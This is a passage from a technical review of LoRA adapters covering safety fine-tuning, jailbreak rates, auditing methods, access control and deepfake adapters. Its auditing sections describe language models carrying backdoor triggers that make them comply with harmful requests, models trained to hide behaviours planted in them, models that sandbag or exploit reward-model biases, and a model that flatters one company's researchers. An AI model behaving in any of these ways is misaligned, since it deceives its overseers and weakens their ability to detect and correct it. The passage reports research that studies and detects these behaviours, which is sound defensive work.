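Llama's knowledge score collapsed after full fine-tuning, but the model probably did not forget its facts. The test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that had forgotten the facts could still score about 25 by guessing. Mou and colleagues examined the answers and found that models fine-tuned this way often refused harmless requests. A shorter or gentler run of full fine-tuning might have avoided this.

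LoRA's advantage also depends on the training method. When Mou and colleagues trained Qwen to prefer a safe response over a harmful one, rather than to imitate safe responses, 29.4% of jailbreaks succeeded after LoRA training, compared with 16.0% after full fine-tuning on the same safety data. LoRA again preserved more mathematical ability.

Mou and colleagues say LoRA does little harm to a model's existing abilities because its update is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the base weights. This is hard to reconcile with Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that strong directions unlike any in the base model cause forgetting. Being perpendicular therefore cannot be enough, and the update must also have little effect on the inputs that the old tasks use.

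In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) obtained a similar result with much smaller adapters. Models trained to reason step by step often lose some of that ability when they are later trained to refuse harmful requests. Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward matrices made three such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about as safe as full fine-tuning did. The models' scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to their original levels, with slight drops in some cases. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting 16 middle layers worked nearly as well as adapting all 48.

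Their theory explains when this should work. It considers a linear model whose starting weights solve an old task perfectly. The inputs for the new task vary mostly in directions that the old task does not use, with a little noise in the directions it does use. This noise does not help predict the new answers, so the best weights for the new task are zero in those directions. Full fine-tuning that runs to completion therefore erases the old solution.

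An adapter of rank r cannot change as many directions. If the new task needs only s of them, the other r − s can damage the old task, whose loss is then at most about

C(r − s)/D

C is the loss of a model that always predicts zero, and D measures how evenly the old solution spreads over its directions (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest). With r = 8 and s = 1, the bound is 45% of C when D is 15.5 and 6% when D is 118.5. A low-rank adapter is therefore safest when refusing is a simple change and the ability being preserved is complex. The theory probably exaggerates the harm from full fine-tuning, because gradient descent removes weights in low-noise directions slowly and real safety training usually stops much earlier.

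When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried a 1.5-billion-parameter model that follows instructions without long reasoning, LoRA no longer gave a good balance of safety and ability. They suggest that following instructions is too simple an ability to benefit. But Mou and colleagues achieved a good balance with instruction-following models of seven and eight billion parameters. Model size, training data or the choice of ability tests could equally explain the difference.

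### Adapters constrained to protect refusals

Several methods try to keep an ordinary adapter from weakening refusals in the first place. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe three of them:

- SafeLoRA subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the safety-trained version. After fine-tuning, it projects the adapter's updates onto the resulting directions wherever the two differ too much.
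- SaLoRA tries to preserve the activations that harmful requests produce.
- AsFT restricts each training step to stay in line with the safety directions.

SC-LoRA, the method of Luo and colleagues, chooses the adapter's starting directions. It measures how a layer's outputs vary on the new task and on examples of refusals, and computes

(1 − β)C₊ − βC₋

where C₊ and C₋ are the matrices of average products between output entries for the new task and the refusals. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that matter for the task but little for refusals, and they become the columns of B. A higher β gives more weight to protecting refusals.

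With β = 0.9, the summarising model gave no answers in the most harmful category and had a summary score of 51.7, above both ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning. With β = 0.5, its summary score was 52.5, and 1.8% of its answers were in the most harmful category. This suggests that protection need not reduce task performance, though the evidence again comes from one run of an easy task. SC-LoRA starts with a nonzero adapter and subtracts that starting adapter from the frozen matrix, so switching the adapter off does not alone restore the base model.

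Protection is weaker when the training data are harmful. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, SaLoRA raised refusals to 99% after harmless training, compared with 95% for LoRA. When a small share of the data was openly harmful, attacks succeeded 84 to 88% of the time with SaLoRA and 94 to 96% with LoRA. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which preserves the pattern of activations linked to refusals, reports much better safety than LoRA after harmful training but lower scores on ordinary tasks.

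*HyperSafe* leaves the adapter unchanged and adds a separate network at inference, with 3 to 4% as many parameters as the model. This reduced harmful answers to below 1% and changed task accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

Constraining the weights may also fail to constrain the activations. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the reckless-speaker directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Yet removing the same directions from the activations had prevented misalignment. The two experiments adapted different sets of matrices, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they show that a method needs testing on behaviour even if it keeps the weights within the intended limits. Steering activations away from a direction can also increase misalignment, which rose from 24% to 51% when Drake and Eberstadt did this with a similar direction during full fine-tuning.

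### From small models to commercial ones

Researchers train these misaligned models on purpose, so they know what changed and can repeat the experiment without the bad data. They can use the models to show that a small update can have broad effects, to test explanations for those effects, and to check whether detection methods find a change that is known to be there.

These rates are weak evidence of how often commercial models misbehave. Typical business data is very different from a dataset of almost entirely bad advice, and commercial models may differ from the tested ones in size, safety training and the filters around them. Even in the published experiments, results from one model do not always hold for another, as Nadaf's failed security-course control and the varied results of Taraghi and colleagues show. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations can't use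 the 27.7% from Nadaf's experiment to estimate its own risk, or treat a low parameter count as evidence of safety. It has to test the model it intends to deploy, with the adapter active.

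## Tests of methods for auditing adapters

A behavioural test can find only the problems that someone thought to test for. A company that receives a fine-tuned model may not know what to look for, and the supplier may not have released the training data. To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers have therefore examined the weights, compared activations with those of the base model, or trained the model to describe the change in words.

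### Planting a behaviour and hiding it from the auditor

Researchers might plant a behaviour for an audit test by fine-tuning a model on conversations that downplay fire risks. The auditor, a person or an AI agent, receives the model without the training data or any description of the behaviour. After investigating, the auditor writes down what the model seems to have learned, and a judge, usually another language model, compares this with the planted behaviour.

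The AuditBench benchmark (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to 56 models. According to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each model has one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a hidden loyalty to one country. The benchmark's creators instilled the behaviours with either example conversations or synthetic documents, then used one of two methods to train each model not to disclose its behaviour. An AI agent questions each model, with or without a special tool, and submits ten ranked guesses about the behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

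AuditBench allows the agent ten guesses, which is generous. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model. The real agent does not have the list, but wrong guesses do not lower its score if one guess is right. AuditBench is therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how far to trust a single report.

The judge's strictness also affects the results. The judge that Shenoy and colleagues use for direct reports accepts the answer that a model does badly at mathematics when it deliberately does badly at number theory, but rejects the answer that a model sometimes communicates poorly when its responses are too long.

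To measure how often an auditing method raises false alarms, a test needs harmless models or harmless inputs as well as models with planted behaviours.

### Monitoring a model along the directions that changed

When an activation a enters a weight matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by ΔWa, where ΔW is the weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular vectors of ΔW to detect backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Their method has four steps:

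1. In every layer, compute ΔW for two matrices, the last one in the attention part and the last one in the feed-forward network.
2. From each difference, take the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

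The directions come from the weights alone, but the auditor has to run the model to use them. The main advantage is that the auditor needs no examples of the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. It separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when the data included 313 prompts with the trigger, but not when it included only ten.

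Watching more directions raises the risk of false alarms. After n ordinary conversations, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in any given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can be lower, because one odd conversation can set new extremes in many directions at once.

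The table gives results for models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method, which here used poisoned human feedback.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, fifth trigger type | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
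| PPO, one trigger type | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan's overall range of 93 to 100% leaves out the fifth LoRA model. Its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", and they believe these were so common in the ordinary conversations that the normal ranges already covered them. The method did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

On the PPO models, a method that uses only the model's answers caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%, so the weight difference adds information. But even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a service with a million conversations a day would get 4,000 false alarms daily. The rate falls as the ranges widen, though a trigger that has widened a range may no longer raise an alarm.

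The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular threat in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models, and a language model summarised the conversations at the two ends of each direction's range. Emoji appeared in 26 of the summaries for Qwen 2.5, but in only one for OLMo and two for Llama. A separate experiment confirmed that Qwen had this habit, which nobody had planted for the test. Given 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

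This kind of audit can find only what the conversations elicit, so it misses a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Some training also leaves no matching direction. In samples of OLMo's public fine-tuning data, 1.7 to 3.7% of the examples were political, yet none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics.

### Classifying adapters from their weights alone

A website that hosts adapters might prefer to check each one as it arrives, without running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether the weights contain enough information for this. Paul made 38 rank-8 LoRA adapters for a three-billion-parameter Llama model:

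- Ten harmless adapters learned to imitate the better responses in a public collection of human preferences.
- Eight learned to prefer the more harmful response, and six the less helpful one. Their training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes one response more likely relative to another.
- Ten came from steering vectors, which are directions in the model's activations. Paul wrote these directly into the adapter matrices without any training.
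- Four came from an earlier trial and played no part in the main analysis.

For every adapted matrix, Paul computed features of the update's size, shape and direction. The size features are its norm and largest singular values. The shape features measure how evenly the singular values are spread. One of these is the stable rank, the same quantity as D in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's bound. A matrix with singular values 10 and 5 has a rank of 2 but a stable rank of (10² + 5²)/10² = 1.25, because one direction dominates. The direction features are cosine similarities between the update's main output directions and those of an average harmless adapter.

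Paul trained a simple classifier on about 70% of the adapters and tested it on the rest, where its AUC was 1.00. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier also separated every pair of groups perfectly, including the two DPO groups. The direction features carried about 10 times as much weight in the classifier as the shape features and 30 times as much as the size features.

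These perfect scores come from a test set of 11 adapters, of which about three were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless adapter in three would have a 30% chance of classifying all three correctly. The comparison of harmless with harmful adapters also doesn't separate purpose from training method, because all the harmless adapters learned by imitation and none of the others did. The comparison between the two DPO groups avoids this problem, since both used the same method and settings. However, its test set had only five adapters, and adapters in the same group differed mainly in how long they trained.

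The classifier failed completely on adapters made in a new way. After learning to separate DPO adapters from harmless ones, it ranked every steering adapter as less suspicious than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. The steering adapters also made the model produce incoherent text, so they may be a poor example of a new training method. Still, the result suggests that the classifier recognises one familiar kind of weight change rather than harmfulness in general. Paul recommends calibrating such a monitor separately for each training method.

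The link to behaviour was also limited. Adapters trained to prefer harmful responses complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the harmless adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance, but the correlation mostly reflects the gap between two tight clusters.

### Using a fresh adapter as a probe

An auditor can also train a new adapter on a suspect model and look at how much the weights have to change. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, tried this on image classifiers with a backdoor that makes them assign any picture containing a trigger to one target class. The auditor has to identify that class without access to the trigger, the poisoned pictures or the original base model.

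For each possible class, they train a small adapter on a few clean pictures of that class. They then measure two properties of its update ΔW relative to the frozen matrix W:

E = ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ and C = cosine similarity between ΔW and W

A backdoor is a shortcut into the target class that the weights already contain. Pushing the model further towards that class should therefore take a smaller update (low E) that is better aligned with the existing weights (high C). Arazzi and Nocera put both measures on a common scale across the classes and subtract the scaled E from the scaled C. The class with the highest result is the main suspect. They repeat the process with synthetic images generated from the model itself, and consider the finding confident only if the same class has the highest result both times.

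When the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training pictures, the top suspect was the right class in 86.7% of cases. The best of three existing methods reached 80.0%. E alone reached 73.3% and C alone 67.2%, so the two measures contain different information. On 48 clean models, the procedure raised 12 false alarms. The false alarm rate was 42% on datasets with ten classes and 8% on those with more, where the two versions are less likely to agree on a class by chance.

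Weaker and subtler backdoors were much harder to find. When 1% of the pictures in a ten-class dataset were poisoned, the procedure flagged about three classes per model. These included the target 42% of the time, compared with about 30% for three classes picked at random. In another attack, the poisoned pictures kept their correct labels, and both versions missed the target in three of four networks.

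This method requires a list of possible answers and a new adapter for each one. An image classifier may have ten or a hundred classes, but nobody can list everything that a language model might have learned to do. The result shows that a new adapter can reveal something about existing weights, but it does not yet provide a way to audit language models.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

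Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for effects of fine-tuning in a model's activations on text unrelated to the training data. They run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random texts, mostly from the web. At the middle layer, they subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, then average the differences over all the texts. If fine-tuning changed only how the model handles text about the fine-tuning topic, the average difference should contain little information about that topic.

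One method of interpreting the difference inserts it into a prompt that makes the model name the token the difference most resembles. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, this produced words such as "Culinary". A second method adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. When the same model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced text about baking methods.

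The test covered 33 models with planted changes. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice. Six more had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An AI agent received the interpreted differences and tried to describe the training. Other agents received only ordinary answers from the models. An interaction in the table is one prompt sent to both the base and the fine-tuned model.

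| What the agent received | Interactions allowed | Broad purpose identified | Most details identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Agents given the comparison did much better than agents without it, even when the latter had ten times as many interactions. But the "broad purpose" standard was easy to meet. For a model trained on false baking facts, an agent only had to recognise that the subject was cake baking, without identifying any of the false facts. All 33 models had a planted change, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these figures.

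The auditor does not need the exact model from which fine-tuning started. For five sets of false facts in two chat models, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent did about as well as before. The auditor still needs a model from the same family, and may need a provenance check to identify one if the supplier does not name it.

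### Training a model to describe its own changes

The agents in these experiments have to interpret vectors or word lists. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how its weights changed. Let W be a base matrix, Δ the change from fine-tuning, and A the update from the new adapter. The order in which they are added makes no difference:

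(W + Δ) + A = (W + A) + Δ

A fine-tuned model that has gained the ability to describe itself is the same model as an interpreter, made from the base model, to which the auditor adds an unknown weight change. Training a model to describe itself and training an interpreter of weight changes are therefore the same problem.

According to Shenoy and colleagues, this first version worked for narrow, known kinds of behaviour but did not generalise to others. They extended it to larger models and more varied behaviours, and call the result an introspection adapter. The main version uses Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and they train it as follows:

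1. Make many fine-tuned models from the same base, each with a known behaviour. There are 682 in eight categories, and the main adapter uses six of the categories. One model always recommends the cheapest home, and another introduces errors only when a user asks it to correct spelling.
2. Write questions such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, with a first-person description of the planted behaviour as the correct answer.
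3. At each training step, pick several of the models, freeze their weights and add the same trainable adapter A to all of them. Adjust A to make each model's correct description more likely.
4. Use the adapter on models kept out of this training and have a judge score the descriptions from 1 to 10. Then use DPO to make accurate descriptions more likely than inaccurate ones.
5. To audit a new model from the same base, add A to it and ask the questions.

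The third step is the important one because a single adapter has to work for all the models, so it cannot succeed by learning one answer. The correct description depends on each model's changes, so A has to use them. Shenoy and colleagues also removed some direct mentions of the behaviours from the training data and mixed in ordinary conversations, so that the adapter could not rely on the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues had found.

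On AuditBench, an agent with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals. The lead over the next-best tool is modest, equivalent to three to four of the 56 models, but the adapter's training had not included AuditBench's behaviours or the training its models received against disclosing them.

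A harder case was a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. It had 52 habits that served this aim. Across 100 questions, the model disclosed 16 of the habits with the introspection adapter and two without it, but it never disclosed the aim. The adapter had been trained to report specific behaviours, usually one at a time, so it had not learned to find a common reason behind many. An auditor might still work out the aim from the 16 reports.

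The adapter also gave partial results on two models trained to underperform on purpose. In an earlier exercise, ten detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the models' answers mentioned some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from similar models that did not underperform. The underperforming models' answers usually got the details wrong, describing the kinds of underperformance in the adapter's training data instead.

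The method's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues say that the adapter often reports behaviours from its training data in models that do not have them, especially the original base model. Adding a category of harmless role-play to the training data lowered the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because this biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. A report from an introspection adapter is therefore a hypothesis to check with a behavioural test.

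The adapter is also worse at reporting behaviours that were in the base model from the start. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours, one of which was giving uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but not to others. When they added the behaviours after training the introspection adapter, it reported them correctly in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already in the base model throughout the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without any adapter, the rates were zero. It is surprising that the adapter reported such behaviours at all, because a behaviour shared by every model in training doesn't help distinguish one model's correct answer from another's.

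In a 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. This suggests that much of the necessary information is already in the model and easy to reach, and that the adapter mostly brings it out. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection in a strict sense.

An adapter-based auditor can also be sensitive to equivalent rewritings of the same weights, as Merrill and Medley found in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026).

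### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Planted behaviours usually come from small datasets whose examples all concern the same thing. Ordinary fine-tuning data cover many subjects, so their effects may be weaker and more mixed. High scores on planted behaviours could therefore exaggerate how well a method would work on models fine-tuned on ordinary data.

Minder and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. A model trained only on examples about cake baking, for instance, can lower its loss by representing cake baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that lay along the trace with the corresponding part from the base model. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their own training data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text, as one would expect if the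 traces were overfitting.

They then mixed unrelated text into the training data for three small models. Even one unrelated example for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for identifying the broad subject. Mixing also made Llama learn the false facts less well, but this loss was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. Those two models still held most of the planted beliefs, although the audit could no longer find them reliably. Ordinary chat training left almost no detectable trace.

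The 91% success rate is thus evidence about narrow fine-tuning and would probably be much lower for a model trained on varied data. This limitation matters less for an adapter trained on a single narrow task, which is a common use of LoRA.

The objection is weaker against the other methods. AuditBench's creators trained its models not to disclose their behaviour, which in one respect makes them harder to audit than a company's model with an accidental bad habit, since that model would usually have had no such training. Zhong and Raghunathan also used a weight-based method to find an unplanted habit, Qwen's tendency to use emoji, although emoji are conspicuous and easy to test for. Paul used only adapters made for the experiment and expects accidental changes to be harder to detect.

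Natural behaviours are also harder to score, because a behavioural test can confirm that an auditor's report is right, but nobody can count the behaviours the auditor missed.

### Whether the methods work after full fine-tuning

Methods developed on LoRA models may rely on features that full fine-tuning does not produce. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions, so an auditor who examines the top 20 directions of the update sees all of it. Full fine-tuning can change thousands of directions, and it rarely produces the intruder dimensions that make some LoRA updates stand out.

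Zhong and Raghunathan tested both kinds of model and detected backdoors at rates of 93 to 100% after full fine-tuning, so the objection doesn't hold for backdoors. However, a backdoor's secret trigger is relatively easy to detect because a few words have to change the model's behaviour sharply. The strongest 20 directions may miss a gradual change in tone or judgement that full fine-tuning spreads over many more directions.

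The question is open for the other weight-based evidence. Paul studied only rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices, and says it is unknown whether the results extend to full fine-tuning. Features such as stable rank would probably have very different values in fully fine-tuned models, so the classifier would at least need new training data. Shenoy and colleagues trained their introspection adapter on models made with LoRA. The adapter does not examine the weight difference directly, so it could still work on a fully fine-tuned model, but its success on LoRA models does not show that it would.

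Comparing activations avoids some of this difficulty, because the method works the same way whatever form the weight change takes. Its results depend more on how varied the training data were. In practice, full fine-tuning and varied data often go together, since full fine-tuning has its clearest advantage on very large datasets. If an audit fails on a fully fine-tuned commercial model, the cause could be the number of directions in which the weights changed, the variety of the data, or both. Researchers could separate these causes by planting the same behaviour with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, each with and without unrelated data, and running the same audit on all four models.

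## Controlling and tracing adapters in use

No audit method can yet establish everything an adapter has learned, but an operator who stores the adapter as a separate file can still control it. The operator can detach it, decide who receives it, or delete it along with whatever it learned from its data. These controls are exact only under conditions that are easy to break in practice.

### Detaching, switching and withdrawing

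| Control | Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detach the adapter to restore the original model | The operator has an unchanged copy of the base weights and removes every trained part | The operator merged the adapter and kept only the rounded result |
| Give different users different adapters | Software outside the model enforces the choice | The operator merges several users' adapters into one shared model |
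| Withdraw data by deleting or retraining its adapter | The data influenced no other trained weights | The base model saw the same documents in pretraining |

Rounding makes a merged adapter hard to subtract exactly, so the operator should keep a copy of the original weights. Some methods, such as SC-LoRA, also alter the base weights before training starts, and detaching the adapter does not undo that change.

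An operator can confirm that the base model's weights are unchanged by comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with an earlier record. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. A match doesn't rule out flaws that were already there when the hash was recorded, so if the base model had a backdoor then, detaching the adapter leaves it in place. Detaching an adapter also removes any improvements it made, such as the resistance to jailbreaks that Mou and colleagues' safety adapters added.

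### One adapter for each body of data

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, designed a system around switching and withdrawal. In their example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at the same hospital ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records, while the finance officer's draws on payroll and supply costs. The system works in four steps:

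1. Divide the documents according to who may read them, and train a separate LoRA adapter on each group.
2. Convert each query into a vector that represents its meaning, and rank the adapters by how well the query matches sample documents from their groups.
3. Exclude the adapters that the user has no right to, and run the base model with the best remaining one.
4. To remove a document, retrain only its group's adapter, leaving that document out.

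The researchers tested this on pages from 21 websites, with one adapter per site. They gave the model the first half of a page from its training data and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on the second half.

| Base model | Correct adapter | Adapter the system chose | Correct adapter barred | Page removed, adapter retrained | Average of the top two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
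| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 |

Perplexity rose sharply when the system barred the correct adapter, but part of that rise is not due to missing knowledge. The system used an adapter for another website instead, which may predict such pages worse than the base model alone. The design is a stronger argument for the guarantee, because the barred weights never enter the calculation and so no prompt can extract information that only they contain.

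The same reasoning supports withdrawal, with two qualifications. First, the base models had probably seen some of the pages in pretraining, because they came from popular public sites such as npr.org and wired.com, and retraining an adapter cannot remove that knowledge. Second, the component that ranks adapters learns from sample documents, so the operator has to refit it if a withdrawn document is among the samples. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning again on all the data. Smaller groups reduce the computation further, but they give the system more adapters to choose between, and it already chose the wrong one 19 to 31% of the time.

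Later systems have put the permission check in other places. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, in which a key in the user's prompt determines which LoRA adapter the model uses. In tests on three datasets, including the Enron emails, the model leaked much less personal information when the key was missing or wrong. But the developers leave hardening the routing against attackers who adapt to it to future work. The routing also doesn't limit what a user with a valid key can extract from the adapter.

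*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is almost impossible to separate cleanly from general abilities, so it proposes steering activations instead of dividing parameters by permission. This is a good objection when the knowledge is already mixed into one set of weights. It has less force against an adapter trained only on the restricted data, because the operator kept that knowledge separate from the start.

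### Combining adapters

A user with access to several groups of documents may need an answer that draws on more than one adapter. Averaging the adapters worked badly in Fleshman and colleagues' tests. With Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral, averaging the top two adapters gave a higher perplexity than excluding the correct adapter, even though the correct one was among the two 82 to 88% of the time. When three adapters were averaged, Gemma's perplexity reached 1,456.

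Testing adapters one at a time cannot rule out such problems, because the network is nonlinear. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, h − 5), the base model gives h = 3, and two adapters each add 2 to h. With either adapter alone the output is still 0, but with both it is 2, so a later layer receives a signal that neither adapter produces by itself. A library of 100 adapters has 4,950 possible pairs, too many to test each one thoroughly.

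*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) combined adapters according to each user's permissions and found that the angle between two updates was a poor guide to how well the combination worked. A merging method that took the updates' directions into account did no better than plain averaging. These results suggest that making updates perpendicular may not prevent interference, but the evidence is weak because the combined Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the factual questions correctly, which leaves little room for the methods to differ.

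Their design also shows how combining adapters can make withdrawing one less effective. Each group's adapter is trained on top of a shared adapter that is active for every user, so deleting the group's adapter does not remove what the shared one learned. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence revealed if a text came from a subject in its training data. The AUC was about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, and they conclude that the system offers no strong privacy guarantee.

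Some of the damage from combining adapters may just be the sum of their separate effects. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) added four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and the share of HumanEval problems solved fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. Applied alone, the four adapters changed the GSM8K score by −4.7, −2.2, −5.3 and +1.6 points (the figure for code comes from a later run). These changes add up to −10.6 points, about the same as the combined loss, so interaction between the adapters isn't needed to explain the GSM8K result. Halving every update before adding it brought GSM8K back to 70.5% and HumanEval to 56.1%.

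### Adapters and base versions

An adapter contains corrections to one particular set of weights, so a commercial service has to track which base model each adapter belongs to. In 2025, Apple released a toolkit for training adapters for its on-device language model. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers have to retrain their adapters when Apple updates it.

Thinking Machines Lab launched a fine-tuning service called Tinker in October 2025. Customers choose an open-weight base model and supply the data and the training program, while the company runs the hardware. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, which lets many customers' runs share the same machines. Customers can download their adapters, and a customer who also has the base weights can detach the adapter, inspect it or move it to another host.

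Public websites don't give that assurance about versions. Aharon and colleagues propose two checks before using a public adapter, and they publish file hashes so that others can confirm they have the same files.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared base | Compare the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the model in use | A false or outdated name |
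| Size of update | Compute the norm of (α/r)BA over all layers and reject the adapter if it is below 1.0 | A large but harmful update |
| File hash | Compare the file's fingerprint with the one recorded at the audit | Any fault that was present at the audit |

They had picked out six adapters for Llama 3.1 by hand, and two failed. One, listed as a code specialist, had an update with a norm of only 0.02, and the model behaved almost exactly as it did without it. The other came from a web page that presented it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its own configuration file named Llama 3. When the researchers added this adapter to the four that had passed, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. (The 61.5% comes from a rerun of the four-adapter test.)

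Aharon and colleagues attribute this damage to running the adapter on the wrong base model. However, the adapter's update had a norm of 46, nearly three times that of the largest adapter that passed, and an update that large might also do damage on the correct base. Running the adapter on Llama 3, the base it was trained on, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Six hand-picked adapters cannot show how common such faults are, so the researchers drew 80 more from Hugging Face search results, half from searches for Llama 3.1 adapters and half from searches for Mistral-7B adapters. Only six passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded properly, 41 named a different base from the one under test, and many of these would work well on the base they name. No Mistral adapter passed, mainly because nearly all were for versions 0.1 or 0.2 and the test used version 0.3. The 7.5% pass rate therefore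 reflects the risk of choosing from search results without checking the version, not the share of public adapters that are defective.

Another 11 failed because their updates had norms below the limit of 1.0. One adapter that passed had a norm of only 1.07 and still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.3 points, so some of the 11 "near-zero" updates, especially those just below the limit, may also have had a real effect.

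A quick behavioural test on ten short prompts caught the empty adapter, because the model with it always predicted the same next token as the base model. The test missed the fault in the Llama 3 adapter, which changed the predictions no more than sound adapters did. That adapter's effect became visible only on a full mathematics test. These checks also do not test for hidden behaviour, and the researchers note that an adapter with a backdoor could pass them.

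### Public adapters for deepfakes

Some adapters are harmful because they work as intended. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted public models made to generate images of identifiable people. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Of these models, 80% were tagged as LoRA adapters.

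The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, using names and descriptions from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 variants targeted a real person, and 96% of those targeted women. The researchers found no sign that any of these people had consented. Some of them were not public figures in the usual sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

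LoRA makes deepfake models easy to produce. According to the makers' descriptions and online tutorials, an adapter needs as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In December 2024, four months after Flux's release, 44% of that month's Flux adapters on Civitai were for deepfakes.

These counts measure supply, not use. A download may lead to no images or to thousands, and the study does not cover adapters shared privately. The tags also understate sexual purposes. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues suggest that makers disguise their intentions to comply with the site's rules. At the time, Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could produce them.

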